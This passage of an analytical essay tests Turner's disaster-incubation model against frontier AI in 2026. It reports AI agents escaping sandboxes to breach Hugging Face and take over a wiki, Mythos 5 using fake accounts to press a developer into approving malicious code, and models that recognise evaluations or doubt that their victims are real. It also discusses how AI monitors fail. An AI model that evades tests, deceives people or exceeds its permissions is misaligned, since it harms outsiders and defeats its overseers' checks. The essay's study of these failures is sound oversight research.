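There are also good reasons for some secrecy. OpenAI told JFrog privately about the flaw in Artifactory, which gave JFrog a chance to fix it before criminals heard about it. The Forum withholds some of its tools because they could help people misuse AI. Competitors must also be careful about antitrust law when they exchange information, and the Forum had to set up legal arrangements before sharing could begin.

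These reasons justify keeping some details from the public. They are weaker reasons for keeping them from a government institute that can protect secrets.

### Publication and assembly

OpenAI could have put together what its own staff knew before the Hugging Face attack without publishing anything.

Publishing reports of hazards does not ensure that anyone will connect them. After the wiki story broke, OpenAI said that before the Hugging Face attack it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. It pointed to three separate publications in which it had reported them, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Anthropic had put Mythos Preview's escape deep inside a very long system card. More documents of this kind would give a diligent reader more information, but would also make it easier to miss something important.

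The wiki takeover was more clearly a failure to publish. The wiki's moderators were deleting pages written by OpenAI's agents but had heard nothing from the company, and other website owners had no reason to look for the same thing. OpenAI already reported regularly to the public on how people misused its products. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists at least seven such reports between February 2024 and June 2025. But OpenAI had no comparable routine for reporting misbehaviour by its own agents. It said in September 2026 that the industry lacked a clear standard for this, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident did not fit neatly into the categories of the European code OpenAI had signed.

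On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorized behaviour and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had earlier refused to answer when Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked, after the Hugging Face attack, whether it knew of similar cases, as Ryan said publicly when the wiki story came out.

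So far, nobody has both the information and the job of assembling it. METR saw inside four companies but avoided comparing them, and its investigators at OpenAI could not look into whether there was a broader pattern. AISI can compare models but has a limited view of how companies train and use them. The Forum passes information among its members, but it hasn't said whether anyone there studies the whole collection for patterns. If companies published nothing, only their own staff could attempt this work, and they would see only their own company's records.

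Five related warnings are easy to pick out after an attack, but beforehand they would be mixed with thousands of harmless reports. The Forum worries that overly broad reporting rules would bury the important ones. Whoever received the reports would also need time to follow up the odd ones and permission to ask a company for its records.

### Whether joining the facts would have changed anything

Two episodes at OpenAI give reasons to doubt the implication of Turner's account that people would have acted differently if they had had all the information. In one, the employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had already made the connection between powerful models and unmonitored tests, and they say no further security measures followed.

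The other episode is METR's assessment, published on 19 May, a week before an internal team at OpenAI saw the message board. METR combined evidence from four companies, warned that small rogue deployments were plausible, and expected them to become harder to stop in the coming months. OpenAI had its own confidential report, yet it ran its July evaluations without monitoring. A general conclusion about what agents could do is easier to set aside, though, than news that they have taken over a particular server.

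Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic found its fourth attack on a real organization while preparing material for METR, after the evidence had been in its files for about seven months. It had disclosed its first three cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and disclosures from Meta and AISI followed within weeks. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's bad news prompts others to check their own records. If so, an announcement about the wiki in June might have started those checks a month earlier.

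An experiment could test Turner's assumption more directly. Researchers could recruit experienced incident responders from other companies and ask them to decide whether to restart the evaluation on 7 July. One group would receive only what OpenAI's leaders knew at the time. The other would also receive the sighting from May, the findings of 27 June and whatever staff then knew about the wiki. Both groups would get their facts mixed with harmless alerts in the proportion OpenAI's staff faced, which OpenAI would have to supply.

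If 80% of the first group restarted the evaluation but only 20% of the second did, scattering the facts probably changed the decision. If both groups restarted it about equally often, either the warnings were too hard to pick out or people understood them and still thought the risk acceptable. Researchers could separate those explanations by asking participants what they believed was happening. They could also tell half of each group that a product launch depended on the result, to see whether a deadline makes people ignore warnings that someone has already put together for them.

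## Whether AI companies share a belief that their systems are safe

Putting the facts together changes people's minds only if the facts contradict something they believe. Turner defined the incubation period by contradictions between events and accepted beliefs about a hazard. The Coal Board, for example, believed its tips would stay where they were. Such a belief is harder to identify in AI, where more than a thousand employees have signed a letter about the risk of losing control of the technology.

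Safety frameworks are the closest thing AI companies have to a shared belief that their systems are safe. In its framework, a company writes down which precautions it considers adequate, and Turner's definition of a disaster includes the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate.

### How the frameworks are meant to work

A company picks an ability that could lead to great harm, tests its new models for it, and adds safeguards when a model has the ability or comes close. The level of ability that requires more safeguards is called a threshold.

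Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it could significantly help somebody with basic technical training, such as a science undergraduate, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic protects models at this level with filters on what users ask and what the model answers, payments to people who find ways past the filters, and security against theft. The next threshold concerns new weapons, which only a few leading specialists could now design. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly sabotage the company's work.

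The last threshold is the automation of research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years' progress into one. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, two years' improvements are equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because the gains multiply.

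Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of these risks is good enough. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would impose the risk anyway.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) explains that OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce a High model's risks before release, and a Critical model's risks during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

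Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company set them by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum ability each would require. If a model reaches a level, the company can release it generally only after an internal body judges the case for its safety adequate.

None of these policies commits a company to believing that AI is safe, but they all assume that a dangerous ability will show up in tests before it does damage, leaving time to add safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face contradicted that assumption, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test of hacking ability, the kind of test meant to reveal such a danger. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,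 said nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Pachocki acknowledged the mistaken belief himself, whereas Turner usually had to reconstruct such beliefs from an inquiry's evidence.

### The charge of unwarranted confidence

In April 2025, well before the break-in, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the policies of five AI companies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but speak only for themselves. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a sensible person would avoid the mines they could detect, try to get a better detector, and allow for the mines that no detector would find. They think the frameworks do best at avoiding known dangers and hardly allow for unknown ones.

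A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability doesn't show that the model lacks it. The testers may have used the wrong prompts, or the model may have held back. Collman and colleagues complain that companies nevertheless write as if a test result and the ability were the same thing. They add the missing words to the companies' sentences, for instance inserting "we believe" where Anthropic had written that certain safeguards were appropriate for its current models.

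Collman and colleagues also found that Anthropic had come close to contradicting itself. The company had promised a compelling case that it was not neglecting any substantial threat, but it had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood the danger well enough. Turner would have recognized this as a hazard that fit no existing category. Collman and colleagues contrast it with the oil industry, where a risk counts as "Unknown" if the organization did not expect it, even if somebody there knew about it. Investigators of accidents and near misses then try to turn unknown risks into documented ones.

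OpenAI soon had a problem that was not on the list. It published its current framework on 15 April 2025 and began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o nine days later. That version had passed every test that could have blocked its release.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish how likely they think they are to cause a catastrophe. That would make overconfidence easier to see, but it wouldn't prevent it. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The critics also believe that superintelligence built with current knowledge would most likely end in disaster, so perhaps no framework that allowed a company to continue development would satisfy them. But their objection to the tests doesn't depend on that belief,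 and it has held up better than some of their details, such as their assessment of OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced that same month.

Coggins and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Barkett and colleagues cite, examined what the replacement requires OpenAI to do, rather than what it describes. They concluded in their title that it "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". This view is understandable, because OpenAI decides when it has reduced a risk "sufficiently", and its leaders can overrule the staff who advise them. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

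OpenAI had to work that out in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was one. It paused some of its work on the model, although nothing guaranteed that it would on Coggins and colleagues' reading of the policy. A policy can evidently influence a company without binding it, but it is unclear whether it would still do so if the delay lasted months instead of weeks.

### The companies' own account

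In February, Anthropic (2026) published a complete rewrite of its policy, along with an unusually frank assessment of the original. It claimed as successes that staff had built better filters against weapons requests because the policy required them, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade governments and rivals to act, but this had mostly not happened.

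Nobody could tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, a more powerful model exists. The company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

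That concedes much of what Collman and colleagues had argued about tests. Anthropic concludes instead that companies should make a reasoned case for a model's safety, using whatever evidence is available, because any fixed list of tests and controls soon goes out of date. This is reasonable, but the case will depend more on the judgment of people who want to release the model.

Anthropic's other argument is that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues more broadly that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. It rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

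OpenAI offers a more modest defence in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It points out that it wrote its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these levels, as a guide to recognizing new abilities and planning for them. On this view, the framework was meant to be revised.

### Learning or drift in four revisions

Barkett and colleagues also propose using policy revisions to tell learning from drift. They would count a revision as learning if it follows safety findings and tightens or sharpens the policy, and as drift if it follows rivals' moves and loosens the policy or adds exceptions for competition.

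OpenAI's April 2025 revision fits both explanations in part. The company abolished its two lower ratings, Low and Medium, leaving only High and Critical. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that the lower ratings did little, since everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released, but says that removing them lost a useful scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was. OpenAI also said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, which is very close to the kind of clause that Barkett and colleagues associate with drift. But it also introduced separate reports on whether its safeguards worked, and presented the whole revision as adding detail. OpenAI had tested and released at least six models or products since the first version, and its rivals had been active too, so the timing doesn't favour either explanation.

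Anthropic made a much smaller change on 14 May 2025. Its policy had required security good enough to stop most attempts to steal a model, with an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version extended the exception to all state-compromised insiders and any other sophisticated insider. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, which would not require theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic first put this security standard into effect that same month, so it eased the requirement just before having to meet it.

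The change followed an approaching deadline, not a discovery about safety or, as far as anyone knows, a rival's move. Barkett and colleagues' test does not account for this kind of change. Anthropic's log of revisions (2026) includes an earlier case. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and then extended the limit to six months. Again it had a good reason, because the short interval had been forcing staff to rush. NASA's engineers also had reasons each time they accepted an eroded O-ring, and the written record will look the same whether a company is sensibly correcting a bad rule or lowering its standards.

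The February 2026 rewrite matters most. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, which it says it can't commit to alone. Anthropic now promises to delay a model capable of automating research if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have all made strong cases that their own models are safe. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic promises only to think hard about pausing.

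By its wording, the change is drift, because Anthropic has built competition into the policy and no longer promises to stop in the case where that promise would hurt the company most. The trigger is less clear. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless ones continued, had "not yet arisen", so it was reacting to a move it expected from competitors but that none had made. It also had new safety information. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating research. Barkett and colleagues assume that such information makes a policy stricter, but here it was part of why Anthropic decided its policy was unworkable.

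The rewrite also added requirements that a drifting company might have avoided. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and must have outsiders review them if a very capable model is involved and the public version omits too much. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand such a review and to approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

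Anthropic has since adjusted the threshold for automated research twice. In April it explained that doubling the pace meant doubling the progress of AI as a whole, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if progress stayed constant only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have halved without AI and AI restored it to normal, AI would have doubled what the company achieved without crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. Both changes made the threshold more precise, which Barkett and colleagues would count as learning, and both ruled out readings under which a model would cross it sooner.

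The threshold may still have had an effect. In November, just before selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. At the time, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, was criticizing Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. If the activated part covers automated research, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed at an inconvenient moment, which would be evidence against drift.

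OpenAI's latest revision is the best example of learning. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its framework, and it cited the break-in and Astra's test results as the two developments that had shown the growing risk. The new monitoring is stricter and expensive. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for the research stage, where the July agents had escaped, as well as for internal use and public release. The company says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. However, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and that it had done so in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

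One of the four revisions looks clearly like learning, two are mixed, and one fits neither pattern. The four are among the more important of the nine revisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made or began between March 2025 and August 2026, so they are not a random sample. Even if all four had looked like learning, the evidence would have been weak, because that would happen one time in sixteen if each revision had an even chance of doing so.

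A larger sample would not fix the problem with timing. AI companies release models so often that almost any revision comes soon after a competitor's release. If four rivals each released a model every two months or so, at random times, about 86% of 30-day periods would contain at least one release. Whether a revision is stricter or looser is more informative. Researchers could show readers the old and new wording of every revision, with dates and company names removed, and ask which was stricter. They could then check whether companies tended to loosen the wording when they were about to violate the old version.

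### People who resigned and people who stayed

The frameworks show what companies are prepared to publish, but some of their staff disagree. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reported that David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

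Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which set out the company's official view of a model's dangers, so few people could know better how that view compares with what staff say to one another. But his one word about the culture doesn't show what he thought was wrong with it. Barkett and colleagues suggest collecting many such accounts and putting them on a timeline with policy changes and rivals' releases. They note that several people who left the leading companies between 2024 and 2026 described standards slipping as successive releases passed without visible trouble.

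In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged staff who care about safety to leave the frontier companies. This could produce the kind of shared belief that Turner described. If the most worried staff left, those who stayed would agree with one another more, and the company would lose the employees most likely to recognize a warning. But worried staff who stay may lend a company credibility without changing what it does.

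This dissent makes it hard to claim that everyone in the industry shares a comfortable belief about AI. It doesn't rule out a shared belief in Turner's sense, because he expected dissidents, who would be the only people not surprised by the disaster. When an organization decides whether to run a test or release a model, it acts on the prevailing view. Both companies released new models in the weeks after Coxon and Robinson resigned.

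### "Safe for now"

According to *AISN #81*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, and he also judged that current models were low-risk. These opinions are compatible if the danger comes mostly from models that nobody has built yet. A 10% risk over ten years would be about 1% a year if it were spread evenly. If the risk were only 0.1% a year for the first two years, it would have to average about 1.3% a year over the remaining eight.

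The nearest thing to a shared belief among the people who run AI companies may be that future systems could be dangerous but present ones will not cause a catastrophe. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have warned publicly about future systems while continuing to release present ones. In November, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. Most of the open disagreement is about how dangerous later models will be and whether the companies are behaving well, and a person could take either side while still thinking that current models will not cause a catastrophe.

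"Safe for now" combines the belief that current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the belief that the companies will notice when that changes. The first has been true so far, but the evidence for the second is much weaker. OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found that it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a biological threshold, and has had to explain three times what its research threshold means. The best evidence for the second belief is that OpenAI, which had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, recognized that Astra had reached Critical before releasing it.

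The assessment in Anthropic's August risk report depends heavily on testers noticing any severe and pervasive misalignment. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that they missed one, but if they did, it claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For example, if "very unlikely" means 2%, "somewhat likely" means 60%, and the flaw would otherwise end in catastrophe, the remaining risk is 0.8%. If "very unlikely" means 10%, the risk is 4%, which few people would call low. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, could be more common than the company believes. That would weaken the tests behind the claim that nothing severe has been missed.

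The belief that AI systems are safe for now is difficult to refute. Worrying forecasts don't contradict it because they are about the future. After each incident, a company can say, accurately so far, that the harm was small, and can raise its risk rating one step, as Anthropic did when it went from "very low" to "low". The belief would be much harder to maintain if a model already in public use were found to have concealed a dangerous ability during its tests, or if a model caused serious harm just after its developer had rated it low-risk. In the second case, the incubation period would already be over.

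A company could gather evidence more easily by retesting its old models. Developers keep getting better at drawing out what a model can do, so they could apply the best current methods to every model they have rated below a threshold since 2024 and count how many should have been rated above it. One mistake in 20 would suggest that the companies usually notice in time. Six mistakes in 20 would mean that people had been using dangerous models while the companies believed those models were safe for now, and that only luck or a lack of interested criminals explained why nothing had happened.

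An anonymous survey could establish how widely staff hold the belief. Researchers could ask employees at several companies how likely an existing model is to cause a catastrophe in the next year, and how likely any AI system is to cause one in the next ten. If the ten-year answers ranged from 1% to 50% but nearly all the one-year answers were close to zero, the companies would share a belief about existing models even though their staff disagree about future systems. If the one-year answers also varied widely, there would be no shared belief for events to contradict, and Turner's model would fit the industry less well than it fits the teams that trusted a particular sandbox.

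## Where the comparison with past disasters fails

Turner built his model from inquiries into disasters, so it doesn't show how often the same features occur in organizations where nothing goes wrong. Even if a survey found that nearly everyone at the AI companies thinks existing models are safe, this would be weaker evidence of an incubating disaster than it seems, because staff at plenty of organizations that never have a disaster presumably also believe their work is safe. This weakness affects every use of the model. AI adds other difficulties, and not all of them count against the idea that a disaster is incubating.

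### A model built only from disasters

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 organizations handling something dangerous are heading for a disaster, and that 95 of those 100 have Turner's features. If 80% of the 1,900 safe organizations also have them, then only 6% of the organizations with the features are heading for a disaster (95 out of 1,615). If only 20% of the safe ones have them, the share rises to 20% (95 out of 475).

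In the 80% case, an inspector who finds the features has learned almost nothing, because the chance of disaster remains close to the initial 5%. Not finding them would be more informative, because only five doomed organizations lack the features, compared with 380 safe ones. The chance of disaster would then fall to about 1.3%.

There is no agreed starting estimate of the probability of an AI disaster, because there are no past AI disasters of this size to count. The starting estimate strongly affects the final one. In the 80% case, someone who starts at 20% ends at about 23%. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree nearly as much after both accept that every item on Turner's list is present.

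Studying more disasters doesn't solve this. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters that identified over thirty recurring causes, such as "no bad news" cultures and pressure for short-term profit. A sample that large can show precisely how common a feature is among failures, but not whether 20% or 80% of safe organizations share it.

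Working backwards from a disaster also makes the warnings look clearer. In *Mastering Uncertainty*'s account of Challenger, engineers had data showing that O-ring damage rose sharply in the cold, and management ignored the trend. But the engineers' data were too limited to persuade the managers the night before the launch, so the trend presumably looked less obvious at the time.

Turner warned against judging decision-makers harshly in hindsight. In passages quoted in *Barry Turner*, he wrote that investigators should study how a decision came to seem rational within an organization's procedures and habits. He also thought that people's ability to prevent disasters was limited, and that even successful precautions depended partly on luck. If so, some organizations in the "safe" group have only been lucky so far, which makes a fair comparison even harder.

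Supporters of Perrow's theory of normal accidents considered Turner's model useful only in hindsight, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). Pidgeon and O'Leary replied in effect that the field had moved beyond "purely post hoc descriptions" and was trying to specify what a safe culture looks like. Some of that work studies high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with few accidents. These could supply the missing comparison, but only if researchers looked for Turner's features in them as thoroughly as inquiries do after a disaster. For example, researchers could collect internal papers written in 2021 at banks that failed in 2023 and at similar banks that survived, then ask readers to score the papers for these features without knowing which banks had failed.

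Defenders of the model usually say that it guides inquiry and isn't meant to predict. The slides from UNESP present the sequence of stages as a guide for investigators. In a book on Turner's theory, Mike Lauder asks whether anyone could have identified the decisive factors without hindsight. He recasts the model as a way to encourage foresight, but his fully worked example still uses a past case.

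This defence is reasonable. If OpenAI's responders had used Turner's model on 5 July 2026, they would have asked whether anyone else had seen the agents do something odd, and that was worth asking whatever the base rate. But a good list of questions is not evidence that a disaster is coming. The case that frontier AI is in an incubation period is weak if it rests on Turner's features alone, and it will stay weak until somebody finds out how common those features are in organizations that turn out to be safe.

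### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being watched, whereas a coal tip moves in the same way whether or not an inspector is there. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports its findings of 2 December. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model tends to behave. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

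The model may have behaved differently in fewer than 96% of cases, since it might have considered whether it was being tested and decided it wasn't, or suspected a test and behaved as it would have anyway. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each audit transcript for signs that awareness of a test affected a specific choice. cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The score doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

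The cause of recent improvements is therefore disputed. During AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or the models' realizing they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

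Suppose one in ten new models has a serious hidden flaw, and a test exposes 80% of flawed models with no false alarms. A clean result then reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. If flawed models usually recognize the test and behave well, and the test exposes only 20% of them, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%. The developer would see the same result in both cases.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran versions of the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour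 as important evidence even when a model's reasoning shows it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour by a suspicious model is much less informative, because the model may have been behaving well for the test.

For now, evaluation awareness strengthens the case for incubation, because companies rely on the belief that tests will reveal a danger in time, despite growing published evidence against it. But Turner's model also requires that somebody had information that could have averted the disaster. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of a test. If a model ever concealed a serious flaw completely, investigators would find no ignored warnings afterwards, and the disaster would not be a failure of foresight in Turner's sense.

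### AI as the monitor

Developers now also commonly use a language model to monitor an AI agent by reviewing its actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Nothing like this existed in Turner's cases. For example, no employee of the Coal Board could read every letter about every tip on the day it arrived and compare it with all the others.

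METR thought routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue. This weakens the case for incubation, because much of Turner's model concerns information that nobody had the time or was in a position to put together.

An AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent it is watching, as one of Anthropic's did when the company tested it on the PyPI attack. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions, and a company adds another that also misses 5%. Both will miss only one dangerous action in 400 if their mistakes are unrelated, but they may still miss nearly one in 20 if they tend to miss the same actions.

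AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. Taylor and colleagues have since tested unreleased models and found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Monitoring can therefore reduce the risk of incubation now but give false assurance later, if companies keep trusting it after it becomes less effective. To avoid this, they would need to measure regularly how many planted cases each monitor misses and whether different monitors miss the same ones.

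### Weeks instead of years

Turner wrote that the three disasters in his 1976 article had been incubating "for a number of years", and he listed time among the things a large-scale error requires. The warnings at OpenAI, however, built up over about two months.

AI companies now release new models within weeks or months of the last. If a company releases a model every two months and needs six months to understand an odd result, it will have released three more models by the time it finishes. Its managers can then say, perhaps correctly, that the new model is different. The company will have missed the chance to learn from the old model, even though nobody decided to ignore the result.

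Outside testers have little time too. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model for which the company bypassed the institute. Whatever the reason, a model can now go on sale and have a successor two months later without the government's testers seeing it before release.

Testing just before release may also come too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to get access to models during development. But OpenAI's chronology supports the argument, since agents were using their message board while the company was still training the model.

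Speed can also expose a false belief sooner. A colliery tip might stand on a spring for years before it slid. But OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a single test, so a weakness in its sandboxes that one agent in a thousand could find was likely to be discovered quickly.

Turner's timescale is therefore a poor guide to AI, but short intervals between models don't rule out a longer incubation. A company may keep the same belief through a dozen models, for example that it will recognize a dangerous ability in time. The pace of releases then somewhat strengthens the case for applying the incubation model, because the company will have released and replaced more models before anyone understands the first warning.

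### What counts as abnormal

People can notice a warning only if they have some idea of what is normal. Lauder considers drawing the line between normal and abnormal one of the main difficulties in identifying a precipitating event. Barkett and colleagues think the line is harder to draw in AI. An engineer can inspect an O-ring, measure the erosion and later reconstruct how the joint failed, but AI developers often can't tell whether a strange behaviour is a worrying anomaly or just how the system works.

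Barkett and colleagues argue that the lack of visible anomalies makes the situation more dangerous, since "what cannot be seen cannot be corrected". They may be right about the danger, but the lack of anomalies can't also be evidence that a disaster is incubating. If visible anomalies support the theory and their absence supports it even more, no observation could count against it.

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma: a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects, but people don't understand those effects until the technology is in wide use. This explains why standards are missing, even if no one has behaved badly.

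The lack of standards is easy to exaggerate, though. OpenAI did not need a new standard for AI to know that breaking into another company's servers was wrong. The comparison with Challenger works fairly well for hacking, where there was already a norm to drift away from. No such norm existed for flattery, so the comparison fits poorly there and Turner's model is the better guide.

### Harm that somebody intends

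Some of the worst harms AI could contribute to would be deliberate, such as a terrorist using it to make a biological weapon. But Turner's definition of a disaster refers to unintended consequences, and the strangers in his cases were careless or lost rather than hostile.

Misuse is deliberate, but it still fits the disaster incubation model in one respect, because a large organization can unwittingly help the attacker. The attacker who stole records from Mexican government agencies used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for some of the work, though neither company intended to help.

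The comparison is weaker for the precipitating event, which Turner thought could be almost any of several errors. An attacker, by contrast, looks for the weakest precaution and can wait for a better opportunity. An uneventful year is therefore weaker evidence of safety from attack than of a machine's soundness, because an attacker may be waiting for a more capable model.

A company may also expect an attack, take sensible precautions and suffer the attack anyway. Turner's model would explain little in that case. However great the danger, the prospect of misuse strengthens the case for incubation only where the people responsible for defence miss or misread warnings.

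### Whether anyone could learn afterwards

The last of Turner's stages, full cultural readjustment, assumes that enough people survive to learn, and that they can work out what happened.

Barkett and colleagues write that a large enough AI failure might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from. The disasters they studied were terrible, but investigators could establish the causes and design reforms.

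Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the argument further in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reason that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people a last chance to shut it down. They think humanity would essentially have lost by the time such a system was acting against people.

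This conclusion also depends on the claims that AI will become far more capable than people, pursue something incompatible with their survival, and gain enough power before anyone can stop it. The incidents of 2026 make it easier to imagine agents defying their restrictions, but they don't establish these claims. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect important institutions to adopt AI slowly, would probably dispute the claim about power. Still, a person who gives the whole argument a small chance of being right has reason to worry, because society could not correct the mistake.

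Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn much from failures that people do survive. They contrast these companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation, near a leak-prone cooling line. The pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA could fix these problems, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies merely retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

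This August 2025 assessment is now somewhat out of date. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 attack and repaired flawed training environments, which amounts to a real investigation of causes. The investigation still falls short of what NASA could do, because Anthropic can't identify the parts of the model that produced the attack the way an engineer can identify a worn wire.

Organizations also often fail to learn from disasters when nothing technical prevents it. Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, found it disturbing that people often know the cause of a disaster beforehand yet do little or nothing to prevent it or its recurrence. Pidgeon and O'Leary name information difficulties and the politics of blame as two common barriers to learning. So AI might lack the stage of learning after a disaster, but organizations have often failed to use that stage when they had it.

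If the model's last stage were missing, a mistake would do much more harm, and no inquiry could ever confirm that the incubation had taken place, so people would have to learn from near misses. The missing stage would not make it any more likely that frontier AI is in an incubation period now.

### Whether there will be a clear warning

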